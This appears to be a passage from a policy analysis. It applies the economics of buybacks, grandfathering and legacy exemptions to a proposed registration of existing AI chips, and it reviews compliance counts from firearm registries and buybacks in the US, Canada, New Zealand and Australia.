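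A buyback may also draw in goods from outside the area. In their economics textbook, Cowen and Tabarrok consider a buyback in Washington, DC, where low-quality guns sell for $84. The United States has so many of these guns that sellers can supply more to the city at about the same price. The program therefore buys guns that would have stayed elsewhere, and the number in the city need not fall. AI chips are much scarcer, but a government that offered more than the world price would face the same problem unless it required proof that the chips were already in the country.

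### Selling now or waiting when value falls

AI chips can lose value quickly, so an owner who keeps a server gives up part of its resale price every year. Holding it for another year is worthwhile if

rental income − running costs > fall in resale value

Suppose the server from the first example earns $140,000 in its first year, about $2 per chip per hour, and costs $20,000 a year to run. Its rental income and resale value both fall by 30% a year. The calculation leaves out interest, penalties and restrictions.

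| Year | Rental income minus running costs | Fall in resale value | Gain from holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 | $78,000 | $42,000 | $36,000 |
| 3 | $48,600 | $29,400 | $19,200 |
| 4 | $28,020 | $20,580 | $7,440 |
| 5 | $13,614 | $14,406 | −$792 |

The owner should sell after four years, when the server is worth about $48,000. If the government wants to buy the server at the start, the price depends on whether the owner can replace it. An owner who can replace it will accept slightly more than $200,000 and buy another, so the number of working servers stays the same. An owner who cannot replace it will want the resale price plus four years of gains, or about $323,000. Two years later, the same owner would accept about $125,000.

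A government can therefore save a lot of money by waiting, but the server will have done two more years of work, including the years when it was most competitive. Waiting saves less if chips hold their value. An owner who expects rental prices to continue rising, as they did in early 2026, will keep a server longer and ask a higher price for it.

A rule that makes resale conditional on registration also weakens as servers lose value. If unregistered servers sell for 31% less, an owner who sells today loses about $62,500, but one who sells in four years loses $15,000. The rule therefore has the most influence on owners who replace their equipment early.

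### Strict rules for new equipment

Exempting old equipment can also affect how long owners keep it. Under vintage-differentiated regulation, rules are stricter for new equipment than for old. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains the consequences with a model of a company that buys identical machines. A new machine is worth buying if

∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)]e⁻ʳᵗ dt ≥ M

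where NR is the machine's yearly revenue before maintenance, C(t) is the yearly cost of maintaining it at age t, r is the interest rate, T is its working life and M is its purchase price. In a competitive industry, companies keep a machine until maintenance costs as much as the machine earns. A rule that makes new machines more expensive discourages purchases, so the revenue from each remaining machine rises until buying a new one pays again. At that higher revenue, older machines are worth maintaining for longer.

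The size of the effect is clearer with simple assumptions. If interest is zero and yearly maintenance costs rise steadily by c dollars each year, the working life is

T = √(2M ÷ c)

If maintenance costs on a $200,000 server rose by $25,000 a year, its owner would replace it after four years. A required $20,000 security feature in new servers would delay replacement by about ten weeks, and a $2,000 feature by only about a week. Cheap requirements for new chips therefore should not delay replacement much, at least for owners who don't object to the requirement itself.

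The economist Howard Gruenspecht applied similar reasoning to cars in 1982. In his model, an owner scraps a broken car if its value once repaired, minus its scrap value, is less than the cost of the repair. Stricter standards make new cars more expensive, so some buyers choose used cars instead. This raises the price of used cars, which makes more repairs worthwhile. Pollution can then increase for a time if older cars are dirtier. Gruenspecht estimated that US carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% in the first four years of the 1981 standards before falling.

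Stavins expects the problem to be worst for goods that wear out and become obsolete slowly, such as power plants and buildings. AI chips usually have much shorter lives, so any delay should end sooner. But the model assumes owners want old equipment only because it is cheaper. A company that stockpiled old chips to evade an agreement could keep them long after other owners had replaced theirs.

### Exemptions that people expect

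An exemption can also change what people buy before a rule starts. Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, developed this argument in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) restates it by comparing legal change to flooding. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on land that floods. Likewise, a company that expects an exemption can ignore the chance that the government will find its product harmful, so it invests too much in making that product.

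A known deadline also gives companies an incentive to buy early. Suppose restrictions will cost $15,000 a year for four years on every server bought after a certain date, while servers bought earlier are exempt. The exemption is worth $60,000 per server. An idle $200,000 server loses $60,000 in value in its first year, so a company could buy one up to a year before it needed it and still break even. If the company thought the rule was only 40% likely, it could buy about four months early.

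Kaplow's conclusion depends mainly on the assumptions that buyers anticipate the exemption and that the new rule is a good one. If the rule is a mistake, discouraging investment may do harm. An exemption also could not have encouraged purchases by companies that had no reason to expect the rule. The argument is therefore much stronger against exempting chips bought after a government announces its plans than against exempting chips bought years before. Setting the cutoff at the announcement, rather than when the rule takes effect, would remove much of the incentive to stockpile.

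If a government does decide to help existing owners, Kaplow generally prefers compensation to an exemption, and an exemption to a delay. Compensation lets the harmful activity stop, while an exemption lets old equipment stay in use and a delay usually lets new purchases escape the rule too. By this reasoning, paying for a retrofit or buying back the chip would be better than exempting it, although the government would have to fund it.

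### The case for exempting old equipment

The cost of changing existing equipment is a good reason for some exemptions. Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, considers a factory that installed a legal smoke scrubber before a better one became available. A new factory should install the better scrubber. The old factory would have to pay for a second scrubber and would gain only the difference between the two. Shavell's model favors an exemption if

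cost of new device + cost of changing over − savings on the old device > reduction in expected harm

The savings from replacing an old device include its resale value and the maintenance it would have needed. In one example, a new device costs $20,000 and would reduce expected harm by $14,000, so society does better to exempt the owner. But if the owner can sell the old device for $10,000, replacing it becomes worthwhile.

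Part of Shavell's argument for exempting existing equipment does not apply to most existing AI chips. An old scrubber already removes some pollution, so replacing it brings less benefit. A chip with no location check has none of that feature's benefit, so adding it brings the full benefit. Shavell recognizes that an exemption may still make sense in such cases if the retrofit is expensive, for example because it interrupts production. The case for exempting chips would therefore be weak if they needed only a software update, but strong if the processor had to be replaced.

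Shavell argues that exemptions are justified more often than Kaplow thinks. In his view, the case against them holds when companies must pay for all the harm they cause, because they will then make sensible decisions about old equipment themselves. But most regulation requires everyone to meet a standard, which can force some owners to make wasteful changes. He accepts that exemptions encourage people to enter a harmful activity early, and that governments should therefore grant fewer of them than his basic model suggests.

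Owners often also argue that they relied on the law as it was when they invested. Kaplow considers this circular, since people can reasonably expect protection from legal change only if governments usually provide it. His discussion of expropriation suggests a narrower version that is harder to dismiss. A government that seizes property without warning may lose investors' trust for years, even if it promises never to do so again. This is a serious objection to confiscating lawfully bought servers without payment, but a much weaker one to a declaration that costs $2,000 and lets the owner keep using them.

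The most common reason for exemptions may be to win political consent. Existing owners know what a rule will cost them and can organize against it, while future buyers often don't yet know that they will be buyers. Stavins gives the example of California car owners who successfully fought retrofit requirements in the 1960s. Established companies may support strict rules for new equipment if these make it harder for competitors to enter.

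An exemption is worth granting if the rule is valuable and would otherwise fail. But an exemption can also win support for a bad rule, and Kaplow warns that companies will lobby harder for special treatment if they expect compensation when it ends. He also notes that large companies with many shareholders can bear the risk of legal change fairly easily. Five such companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, which puts them in the strongest position to demand an exemption even though they are among the owners who need one least.

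## Counts from firearm registries, amnesties and exemptions for guns already owned

Many governments have asked people to register guns they already own, with widely varying results. When US officials asked owners to register a newly restricted type of gun, most appear not to have done so, and by several estimates fewer than 5% of the guns were registered. Canada, which registered ordinary hunting guns until 2012, and New Zealand, which has done so since 2023, got a much larger share registered. Both also licensed gun owners. For Connecticut and New York, the best-known estimates of how many restricted guns existed came from the gun industry's trade association, which opposed the laws.

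### The 1968 machine-gun amnesty

The National Firearms Act of 1934 required owners to register machine guns, silencers, short-barreled rifles and a few other weapons. Officials had to share the records with state and local police on request, so anyone who registered an illegal gun supplied evidence for a prosecution. In January 1968, in *Haynes v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled that requiring these owners to register violated their right against self-incrimination.

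Eric Larson, who testified to Congress several times about errors in the firearm register, described Congress's response in *Small Arms Review* in 2000. Lawmakers barred prosecutors from using a registration as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offenses, made the records confidential and created an amnesty from November 2 to December 1, 1968. BIS's self-disclosure procedure gives exporters no such protection.

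The 1968 machine gun amnesty did not require owners to submit fingerprints or photographs, and it let them register a weapon even if their state banned it. It also covered guns stolen from the military and let felons keep the guns they registered, according to Forgotten Weapons' *What You Didn't Know About the 1968 Machine Gun Amnesty*.

Owners registered about 65,000 weapons of all types. By 1996 the federal firearms agency, ATF, had reduced the figure to about 57,200, partly because it reclassified some weapons as collector's items. No one knows how many weapons remained unregistered. Dan Shea, who has long campaigned for a second amnesty, wrote in the same magazine in 2009 that ATF believed owners had left ten machine guns unregistered for every one they registered. That would mean they registered about 9% of the machine guns, but Shea does not say how ATF arrived at the ratio.

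Weapons not registered within the 30 days legally became contraband that owners could only forfeit or surrender, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007) explains. But ATF ran a further "amnesty" for a number of years after the deadline, according to Larson. Treasury auditors found that this may have been illegal, because ATF had not published the required notice. The law allows further amnesties of up to 90 days each, but in 2009 Shea was still asking for one. A person who inherits an unregistered war souvenir therefore has a strong reason not to report it.

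The register also went out of date. In the late 1990s, auditors found that it still listed dead people as the owners of an estimated 100,000 or more weapons, according to Larson.

### Prices of exempt guns after 1986 and 1994

On May 19, 1986, Congress closed the register to new machine guns for private citizens, who can now buy only those lawfully registered before that date. The register held 391,532 machine guns in November 2006. Fewer than that are exempt, because the total includes newer guns made for the police.

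The supply of exempt guns can only shrink, and they have become very expensive. An exempt M16 rifle now sells for tens of thousands of dollars, while police departments can buy new automatic rifles for a small fraction of that. People who registered guns in 1968 to avoid prosecution ended up with a valuable asset. A new machine gun is also hard to pass off as an exempt one, because the register lists serial numbers and ATF must approve each transfer in advance.

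The federal assault-weapons ban, in force from 1994 to 2004, had no register. It prohibited new semi-automatic guns with certain military-style features and new magazines holding more than ten rounds, but people could keep and resell those made earlier. *Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, 2004) estimated that the exempt stock included about 1.5 million assault weapons and 25 million guns with large magazines. Importers then brought in nearly 5 million foreign magazines made before the ban, so the exempt stock in the United States grew after the law took effect.

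The share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72% in the six cities Koper examined. The use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s, which he attributed largely to the huge stock of exempt magazines. Limiting the exemption to magazines already in the country would have kept out the later imports but left in circulation the far larger number that Americans already owned.

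The ban also encouraged manufacturers to produce more before it took effect. Koper and Roth (2002), in *Impact of the 1994 Federal Assault Weapons Ban on Gun Markets*, found that assault-weapon prices rose substantially around the time the ban passed, then fell in the following months because manufacturers had greatly increased production. Kaplow's argument about expected exemptions predicts this rush to produce. The fall in prices also means that an exemption raises the price of old goods for long only if manufacturers cannot make enough to meet demand before the cutoff.

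### Registration in Connecticut, New York and Illinois

Connecticut and New York passed stricter bans in 2013, after the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut. Both let owners keep their existing guns if they registered them. Connecticut received 50,242 applications by its December 31, 2013, deadline, according to BuzzFeed's *There Are More Than 50,000 Assault Weapons In Connecticut*.

There are two main estimates of how many guns Connecticut residents should have registered. Haar explains the lower one in *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*. Connecticut residents buying rifles from retailers went through 460,000 background checks between November 1998 and October 2013. About a quarter of the rifles sold in that period were AR-15s, the best-known type of assault weapon, which suggests that the state had about 115,000 of them. By this estimate, residents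 registered 44% of the guns they should have.

The 115,000 figure is probably too low because it leaves out private sales and other banned models. It also applies the average AR-15 share to the whole period, although background checks were most numerous in the last three years, when the AR-15 was especially popular.

The higher estimate is 350,000, but sources disagree about what it counts. Haar treats it as the number of unregistered rifles, which implies coverage of about 13%. *Are The Wheels Coming Off In Connecticut?*, an article in the National Rifle Association magazine *America's 1st Freedom*, cites it as an estimate of the number of owners by the National Shooting Sports Foundation, a trade association. Coverage would then be even lower, since some owners have several such guns.

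New York's result was worse. Hudson Valley One's *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (2016) reports that 23,847 people registered 44,485 guns, a count that state police refused to release until a radio host won a two-year court case. It cites a trade association estimate of about 1 million eligible firearms, which gives coverage of 4%. The Trace's *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (2015) describes the same estimate as up to a million owners rather than firearms. In the Utica Observer-Dispatch's *SAFE Act under assault* (2015), a gun advocate said New Yorkers had 2 to 4 million assault weapons, which would put coverage at 1% to 2%.

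The two states can be compared without any of these estimates. Connecticut has about a fifth of New York's population but registered more guns, according to the New York Daily News' *Low registration stats suggest low compliance with Gov. Cuomo's landmark SAFE Act* (2015). That is more than five times as many per resident. Part of the gap could be because a larger share of Connecticut residents owned such guns.

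Illinois banned assault weapons in January 2023 and gave owners until the end of the year to register those they already owned. Just over 29,000 people registered nearly 69,000 weapons, according to NPR Illinois (2024). The registrants were about 1% of the 2.5 million people with a state firearm owner's card, but many cardholders own no banned gun, so 1% is not an estimate of compliance. Only about 4,900 people had registered by the end of November, according to Capitol News Illinois, so roughly five in six registrants filed in December.

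### The 2023 registration of pistol braces

A stabilizing brace attaches to the back of a large pistol and helps the shooter hold it steady. For about a decade, ATF treated some braced pistols as ordinary handguns. In January 2023, it reclassified most of them as short-barreled rifles, which federal law requires owners to register. Owners had until May 31 to register without paying the usual $200 tax.

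ATF received 255,162 applications. Huffman (2023) quotes a report that compares this number with two estimates of how many devices exist. ATF's assessment of the rule estimated 3 to 7 million, which means owners registered 4% to 9% of them. The Congressional Research Service estimated 10 to 40 million, which would lower the share to 0.6% to 3%.

These percentages understate compliance because registration was only one of several legal options. ATF's *Affected Parties and their Options Under the Stabilizing Brace Final Rule* also let owners remove the brace, fit a longer barrel, destroy the gun or hand it in. An owner who removed the brace at home complied but does not appear in any count. The figures therefore show how much of the stock ATF could trace afterward, but not how many people broke the law.

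A court later struck down the rule. ATF's *Information Regarding Pending NFA Forbearance Applicants* set a deadline of November 10, 2025, for people to withdraw applications that were still pending. By 2026 ordinary braced pistols no longer needed registration, so many owners who had ignored the rule did not have to do anything further. Owners who had registered theirs remained in "a distinct legal position," according to FastBound's *Are Pistol Braces Legal Again*.

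### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada tried to register every rifle and shotgun. In 1995 the Department of Justice told Parliament that the firearms program would cost C$119 million and bring in C$117 million in fees, for a net cost of C$2 million, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). The office later found that the reported net cost had reached C$946 million by March 2005. It had abandoned part of its 2002 audit because the program's financial data were unreliable.

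The program nonetheless had almost 7 million firearms on its register by March 2004, and almost 2 million Canadians had licenses, according to a statement on openparliament.ca. The public deadline had been December 31, 2002, according to a minister's statement on the same site (2002). The net cost works out at about C$135 per registered gun, though that money also paid for licensing the owners.

The share of Canada's guns that were registered is uncertain because estimates of the total number relied largely on surveys, and owners who planned to ignore the law had a reason not to tell interviewers about their guns. But Canada registered 7 million guns, over a hundred times as many as either Connecticut or New York, with a population less than twice New York's, so it clearly reached far more of its gun owners.

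Canada's Parliament ended the registration of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012 and ordered officials to destroy the records. The registry's high cost had made it easy to attack politically.

### New Zealand's registry since 2023

New Zealand already licensed gun owners but had no record of most of their guns. It opened a registry on June 24, 2023, and gave owners up to five years to complete their entries online for free, according to Inside Government. Owners must register all their guns sooner if they renew a license, buy a gun or change address, according to Scoop's *Firearms Registry Cracks 400,000th Firearm*.

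By August 31, 2026, the registry held 715,982 firearms, according to the Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Public Dashboard* (2026). The registry covered 153,311 of the country's 218,271 active license holders, or 70%, up from 24% two years earlier.

The triggers seem to account for much of this success. According to the NZ Herald, about 72,000 license holders had registered by the end of January 2025, but only around 30% of them had done so without waiting for a trigger. That means only about 9% of all license holders had registered early by choice, even though registration was free. The others were not breaking the law, because their deadline was still years away.

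The total number of lawfully held guns is still an estimate. In June 2026, New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) projected that the registry would hold 1.1 million guns by mid-2028. This assumes license holders who had yet to register own about five guns each, as registered holders do. But over the next ten weeks, the registry gained about 15,200 people and only 32,500 guns, roughly two per person. Repeating the calculation with the August figures gives 1.02 million.

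The 70% figure also excludes anyone without a license, including criminals with illegal guns. Even license holders who have registered could have failed to list all their guns. The police expect the finished registry to be a complete record of lawfully held guns, but it could be that without including any illegal guns.

### The counts compared

The percentages in the table are coverage by number of guns, except for New Zealand.

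| Program | Stock estimate | Number registered | Deadline | Penalty for owners who do not comply | Incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US amnesty, 1968 | Unknown; ATF reportedly guessed that 10 machine guns went unregistered for each one registered | About 65,000 weapons of all types (perhaps 9% of machine guns) | December 1, 1968 | Up to 10 years in prison | Immunity and legal ownership |
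| US machine-gun freeze, 1986 | Unknown | 391,532 in 2006, including newer police guns | May 19, 1986 | Up to 10 years in prison | Legal resale at a high price |
| US assault-weapons ban, 1994 | 1.5 million weapons; 25 million guns with large magazines | No registration | None | None for exempt goods | Automatic exemption |
| Connecticut, 2013 law | 115,000 to 400,000 | About 50,000 (13–44%) | December 31, 2013 | Possible felony charge | Keeping the gun |
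| New York, 2013 law | 1 to 4 million | 44,485 (1–4%) | April 2014 | Misdemeanor or felony charge | Keeping the gun |
| Illinois, 2023 law | Unknown | Nearly 69,000 | December 31, 2023 | Criminal charge | Keeping the gun |
| US pistol braces, 2023 | 3 to 40 million | 255,162 applications (0.6–9%) | May 31, 2023 | Up to 10 years in prison | Waiver of the $200 tax |
| Canada's long-gun registry | Uncertain, based largely on surveys | Almost 7 million by 2004 | December 31, 2002 | Possible criminal charge | Keeping the gun |
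| New Zealand's registry | About 1.0 to 1.1 million lawful guns | 715,982 (70% of license holders) | Mid-2028, or earlier if triggered | None until the duty applies | Free registration; needed to renew a license |

Penalties do not explain the differences in coverage. Under U.S. federal law, owners of unregistered braced pistols faced up to ten years in prison, yet few registered them. New Zealand reached most license holders before its general deadline.

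### Why owners did not register

Gun groups most often cite fear of later confiscation as the explanation. According to Forgotten Weapons, some owners in 1968 saw the amnesty as the first step toward a ban. In a 2024 thread on a New Zealand hunting forum, *Firearms Safety Authority Firearms Data & Public Information*, one owner said he would not register before he had to because he distrusted the registry. He also worried that criminals would use leaked data to find guns to steal, a separate fear that better data security might reduce.

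The history partly supports both sides. Americans who registered machine guns in 1968 could keep them, but Australia, New Zealand and Canada have all since required owners to surrender some lawfully bought guns for compensation. In the declaration model, this risk is the expected cost of later restrictions, and only owners who declare bear it.

Low counts are consistent with fear of confiscation, but they do not measure how much that fear matters. The US states asked people to register guns that lawmakers had just called too dangerous to sell, so owners had good reason to expect further restrictions. Canada and New Zealand mostly registered ordinary hunting guns and got much better results, but they also had national licensing systems and allowed more time. The counts are not enough to separate these effects. New Zealand's experience suggests that fear of confiscation need not prevent high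 coverage, since its registry opened only four years after the government had banned most semi-automatic guns and bought them back.

On September 23, 2026, New Zealand moved gun regulation from the police to an independent agency to try to increase trust. In the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026), the minister responsible argued that people are more likely to comply when they trust the regulator. The latest count predates the change, so it cannot show whether she is right.

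Weak detection is easier to document. Connecticut official Mike Lawlor told Connecticut Public (2014) that the state did not know how many illegal guns remained and would not go looking for them. He said "if you get caught with it, you're in a lot of trouble," but added that an otherwise law-abiding owner probably would not get a felony conviction the first time. ATF's director told Congress the agency would not knock on doors to find braces, according to GunMag Warehouse's *Massive Non-Compliance with ATF's Pistol Brace Rule*. In Illinois, enforcement depended heavily on where the owner lived.

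These statements fit the model's prediction that a severe penalty has little effect if owners do not expect anyone to find the gun. But detection was also weak in Connecticut, which registered far more guns per resident than New York. To measure the effect of detection, a government would have to increase inspections in some areas and compare registrations there with those elsewhere.

Ignorance of the rule probably mattered most in 1968, when the amnesty lasted only 30 days and, according to Shea, received little publicity. GunMag Warehouse believes that some brace owners never heard of the 2023 rule but that most deliberately ignored it, though it cites no survey. The late rush in Illinois shows that many of those who registered responded to the deadline, but it does not explain why others did not register. They may have missed the news or decided to take the risk. A state that licenses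 owners could cheaply test whether ignorance was the reason by writing to a random sample of licensees and counting the additional registrations.

Owners also had reason to wait if they expected a rule to be repealed, especially the rule on pistol braces. On May 23, 2023, eight days before the registration deadline, a federal appeals court blocked enforcement against the rule's challengers (The Trace, 2023). The order did not appear to protect other owners, but it suggested that the rule might not survive. Daily counts could show whether applications fell after the ruling, but ATF's figure is a single total.

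Owners who expected the brace rule to fail were right, which may make people less willing to register under the next contested law. Governments could reassure them by promising not to keep the records if the law is struck down. *SB1221* (2025), a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, would require police to destroy all registration data if a final court ruling struck down the state's ban. Such a promise would protect owners who doubt that a law will last, but not those who expect it to survive and become stricter.

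## Counts and evaluations of firearm buybacks

Australia, New Zealand and Canada banned certain guns and then paid owners to give them up, so an owner who refused the money still had to dispose of the gun or break the law. US city buybacks are voluntary and usually pay for any gun. Australia's compulsory buyback in the 1990s collected about a fifth of all privately owned guns in the country, while the median US city buyback collected 157 guns. Even governments that imposed a ban have rarely known how many banned guns existed, so they could seldom calculate what share they had collected.

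### Australia in 1996 and 1997

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, with an AR-15 rifle, which the state did not require owners to register. Twelve days later, Australia's police ministers agreed on laws banning self-loading rifles, pump-action shotguns and some other guns. Owners handed in more than 640,000 guns at a cost of $230 million (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021, *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?*), or about $360 per gun.

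The often-quoted figure of 20% is the surrendered guns' share of all privately owned guns, including types that remained legal. It implies a total of about 3.2 million guns but does not measure the share of banned guns that owners surrendered. If the banned types made up a quarter of all guns, owners surrendered 80% of the banned guns. If they made up 40%, owners surrendered half.

Australia paid for guns according to their make and type, an approach New Zealand later copied. Replacement was slow because Australia had no gun manufacturers and imported only about 30,000 guns a year. At that rate, importers would have needed 21 years to bring in as many guns as owners had surrendered.

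Researchers disagree about how buybacks affect deaths. Leigh and Neill linked surrendering more guns to fewer gun suicides, but Chapman and colleagues found a similar pattern in deaths that did not involve guns.

### The buyback after the Bondi Beach attack

Australia announced another national buyback after the Bondi Beach shooting of December 2025, but by December 2026 only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The other six states and territories had set up their own schemes or ruled out a buyback. The Capital Territory can add few guns because it has only 23,000, according to CNA's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026).

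New South Wales tied its buyback to a new limit of four guns for most owners (The Straits Times, *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack*, 2026). The new restrictions affect up to 274,000 guns and about 50,000 license holders, according to Xinhua's *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack* (2026).

The state began collecting on November 2, 2026. In the first month, owners surrendered 1,949 guns, or 0.7% of the 274,000. Another 2,158 applications covered 8,946 more guns, which would raise the share to 4%. One month is too short to judge the program, especially because owners elsewhere have tended to act just before a deadline.

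The payment schedule gives some owners another reason to wait. The government currently pays between A$450 and A$1,000 for most guns, but from early 2027 it will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable ones. The early returns will therefore probably overrepresent cheap guns. The four-gun limit has a similar effect, because an owner with eight guns can usually choose which four to keep.

### New Zealand in 2019

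New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns less than a month after a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019. The buyback ran from June 20 to December 20 that year. The fullest account is the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). By February 2020, police had collected at least 58,000 banned guns and approved gunsmiths had permanently modified others to make them legal, for a total of 61,332 guns collected or modified.

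Police estimates of the number of banned guns ranged from 54,910 to 240,000. The police multiplied a rough total of 1.15 to 1.2 million guns in the country by a guess at the share the ban covered, between about 5% and 20%. An economic research institute that reviewed the estimates had medium confidence in the total but low confidence in the share. Import categories did not match the legal definition, and owners could turn a legal gun into a banned one by adding a large magazine.

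Police had good records for only one group, the military-style semi-automatics that required a special endorsement on the owner's license.

| Guns counted | Number | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banned guns collected or modified, against the lowest estimate | 61,332 | 54,910 | 112% |
| All banned guns collected or modified, against the highest estimate | 61,332 | 240,000 | 26% |
| Recorded military-style guns handed in | 10,009 | 15,037 | 67% |
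| Recorded military-style guns handed in or being processed | 14,220 | 15,037 | 95% |

The lowest estimate was clearly too low, since police accounted for more guns than that. If the highest was correct, almost 180,000 banned guns remained. The registry that opened in 2023 suggests that the estimate of all guns was about right, but the registry would not show banned guns that owners had kept illegally.

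The 95% figure is the most reliable of these, but police had collected less than 95% of the guns. The figure includes 4,211 cases still in progress, some of them applications to keep a gun for pest control, a collection or another permitted use. Police were still following up on the remaining 817 guns. Some of these were awaiting modification or had become legal, and others may have been errors in the records.

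New Zealand's Auditor-General concluded that police had run the buyback well, but he could not say how fully owners had complied or whether the program was worth the money. He recommended that police find out how many owners had complied. Payments to owners were on track to reach about NZ$120 million, or roughly NZ$2,000 per gun including parts and magazines. Administration was expected to cost up to NZ$35 million, nearly twice the original estimate.

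### Canada's program since 2020

Canada banned more than 1,500 models of what the government calls assault-style firearms on May 1, 2020, and extended the ban to more than 2,500 models in 2024 and 2025. Each ban came with an amnesty that protected existing owners from prosecution while they disposed of their guns, and the 2020 amnesty is still running more than six years later.

The government had already extended all three amnesties to October 30, 2026, when the Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban. In June, the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending Certain Orders Declaring an Amnesty Period* (2026) extended the amnesties again, until 90 days after the appeals end. The court will probably rule in 2027.

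Owners' legal position therefore did not change on October 30. In *REMINDER*, a notice from the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, Wilson (2026) told members they could let the date "come and go without worry."

Individuals had from January 19 to March 31, 2026, to declare their guns for payment, and the government did not extend the offer. They declared more than 68,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). By June 4, businesses had claimed payment for more than 61,900, in addition to the 12,000 that the government had collected from them in an earlier phase. The total was about 142,000, but only the 12,000 were certain to have been destroyed by June 4. The government was due to continue collecting the others into the fall.

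More than half of the 142,000 guns came from businesses. A dealer with banned stock can neither sell it nor easily hide it from inspectors, so these guns were probably the easiest to collect. The total is weaker evidence about individual owners, who could more easily keep a gun at home.

Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) puts the share of banned guns surrendered at 41%. This implies that Canadians owned about 166,000 banned guns if the percentage refers to the 68,000 that individuals declared, or about 346,000 if it refers to all 142,000. Both totals are uncertain because the government lacks records for many of the banned models.

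As with the US rule on pistol braces, the court case gave owners a reason to wait. But the Supreme Court agreed to hear it only 12 days before declarations closed, and the latest amnesty extension came two months after that. Neither event can explain low participation in January and February, though the lawsuits might, since they had been going on since 2020.

Owners who did not declare may be hoping for another offer. The public safety minister said in late October that the buyback was nearing its end (Dhaliwal, 2026, *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*). The coalition's president accused the government of abandoning its promise of compensation. If the court upholds the ban and the government pays latecomers, owners will have learned to ignore the next deadline. If the court upholds the ban and the government doesn't pay, those who still have guns will have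 to give them up without compensation, and some may hide them instead.

### Voluntary buybacks in US cities

Baltimore held the first US buyback in 1974, paying $50 per gun and collecting about 13,500. Few cities have collected as many since. Ferrazares and colleagues found 339 buybacks in 277 cities between 1991 and 2015, and the median one collected 4 guns for every 10,000 people in the county. Americans own about 1.2 guns per person, or 12,000 for every 10,000 people. If ownership in these counties matched that average, the median buyback collected about 0.03% of local guns, and the mean was about 0.1%.

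A 2015 buyback in Worcester, Massachusetts, brought in 271 guns. A single shop in the city was selling more than 3,100 a year, enough to replace those guns in about a month.

Ferrazares and colleagues also tested whether buybacks reduced gun crime. Their main data covered 94 buybacks in 43 cities and came from 245 police agencies that each served at least 50,000 people. They compared the change in gun crime after a buyback with the change over the same months in cities that had not held one. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if crime in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The trends were similar before the buybacks, and crimes without guns did not change significantly afterward, which supports the comparison.

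*Have U.S. gun buyback programs misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2025) found no reduction in gun crime, gun homicides or gun suicides after buybacks. The published version rules out, with 95% confidence, a fall in gun crime of more than 1.2% in the following year. The working paper also reports a rise in gun crime of about 7% in the first two months, but this was not statistically significant under a stricter test.

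These results are strong evidence against the usual city buyback, but they are little help in predicting the effects of a program that collected a fifth of all guns, because no US city has come close to that share. Charbonneau (2023), in the RAND review *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*, cautions that researchers could miss meaningful effects when buybacks collect so few guns.

The participants are also unlikely to be the people cities most want to reach. In the case studies that Ferrazares and colleagues cite, 59% were over 55, and the typical participant lived outside the city and had an above-average income. More than half of those who sold a gun had another at home. About a quarter said their guns did not work properly, and more than half of the guns had been gifts or inheritances. People seem to use city buybacks mainly to dispose of unwanted guns.

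Boston tried to avoid this in 2006. It paid $200 per gun, required proof that the seller lived in the city, and put its collection points and advertising in high-crime areas. All 1,019 guns it collected were handguns, the type criminals use most. Shootings fell by 30% over the next four years, but the buyback was part of a larger campaign against violence, so its own contribution is unknown.

### Prices, deadlines, collection points and records

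New Zealand's price list offers the best evidence on compensation. The accounting firm KPMG set a base price for each model from its market value just before the Christchurch attacks. Owners received 95% of that price for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition. Of the guns handed in, 58% were new or nearly new and only 2% were in poor condition. US cities paid between $25 and $450 per gun, often less than it was worth, and received many guns that did not work.

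Price is only part of the explanation. An American who turns down a city's offer can legally keep the gun or sell it elsewhere, but a New Zealander who turned down the police offer could not legally keep the gun without special permission. No study has varied the payment within a compulsory program to measure the effect of a higher price. In a survey at New Zealand's collection events, 78% of respondents considered their payment fair, but the survey did not include people who stayed away.

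A detailed price list also takes time to get right. New Zealand's list grew from 314 models to 454 in four months, and police raised the payments on 273 items that owners had already handed in. KPMG had to make sure owners could not earn more by dismantling a gun and selling the parts to the government separately.

The deadline prompted gun owners in New Zealand to act, and police noticed more guns arriving as December 20 approached, as had happened in Australia. The late rush continued despite a data breach on December 2, when a gun dealer gained access to 436 owners' records. Canada weakened its deadline by repeatedly postponing the date on which possession would become a crime, which left only the loss of payment to encourage owners to act.

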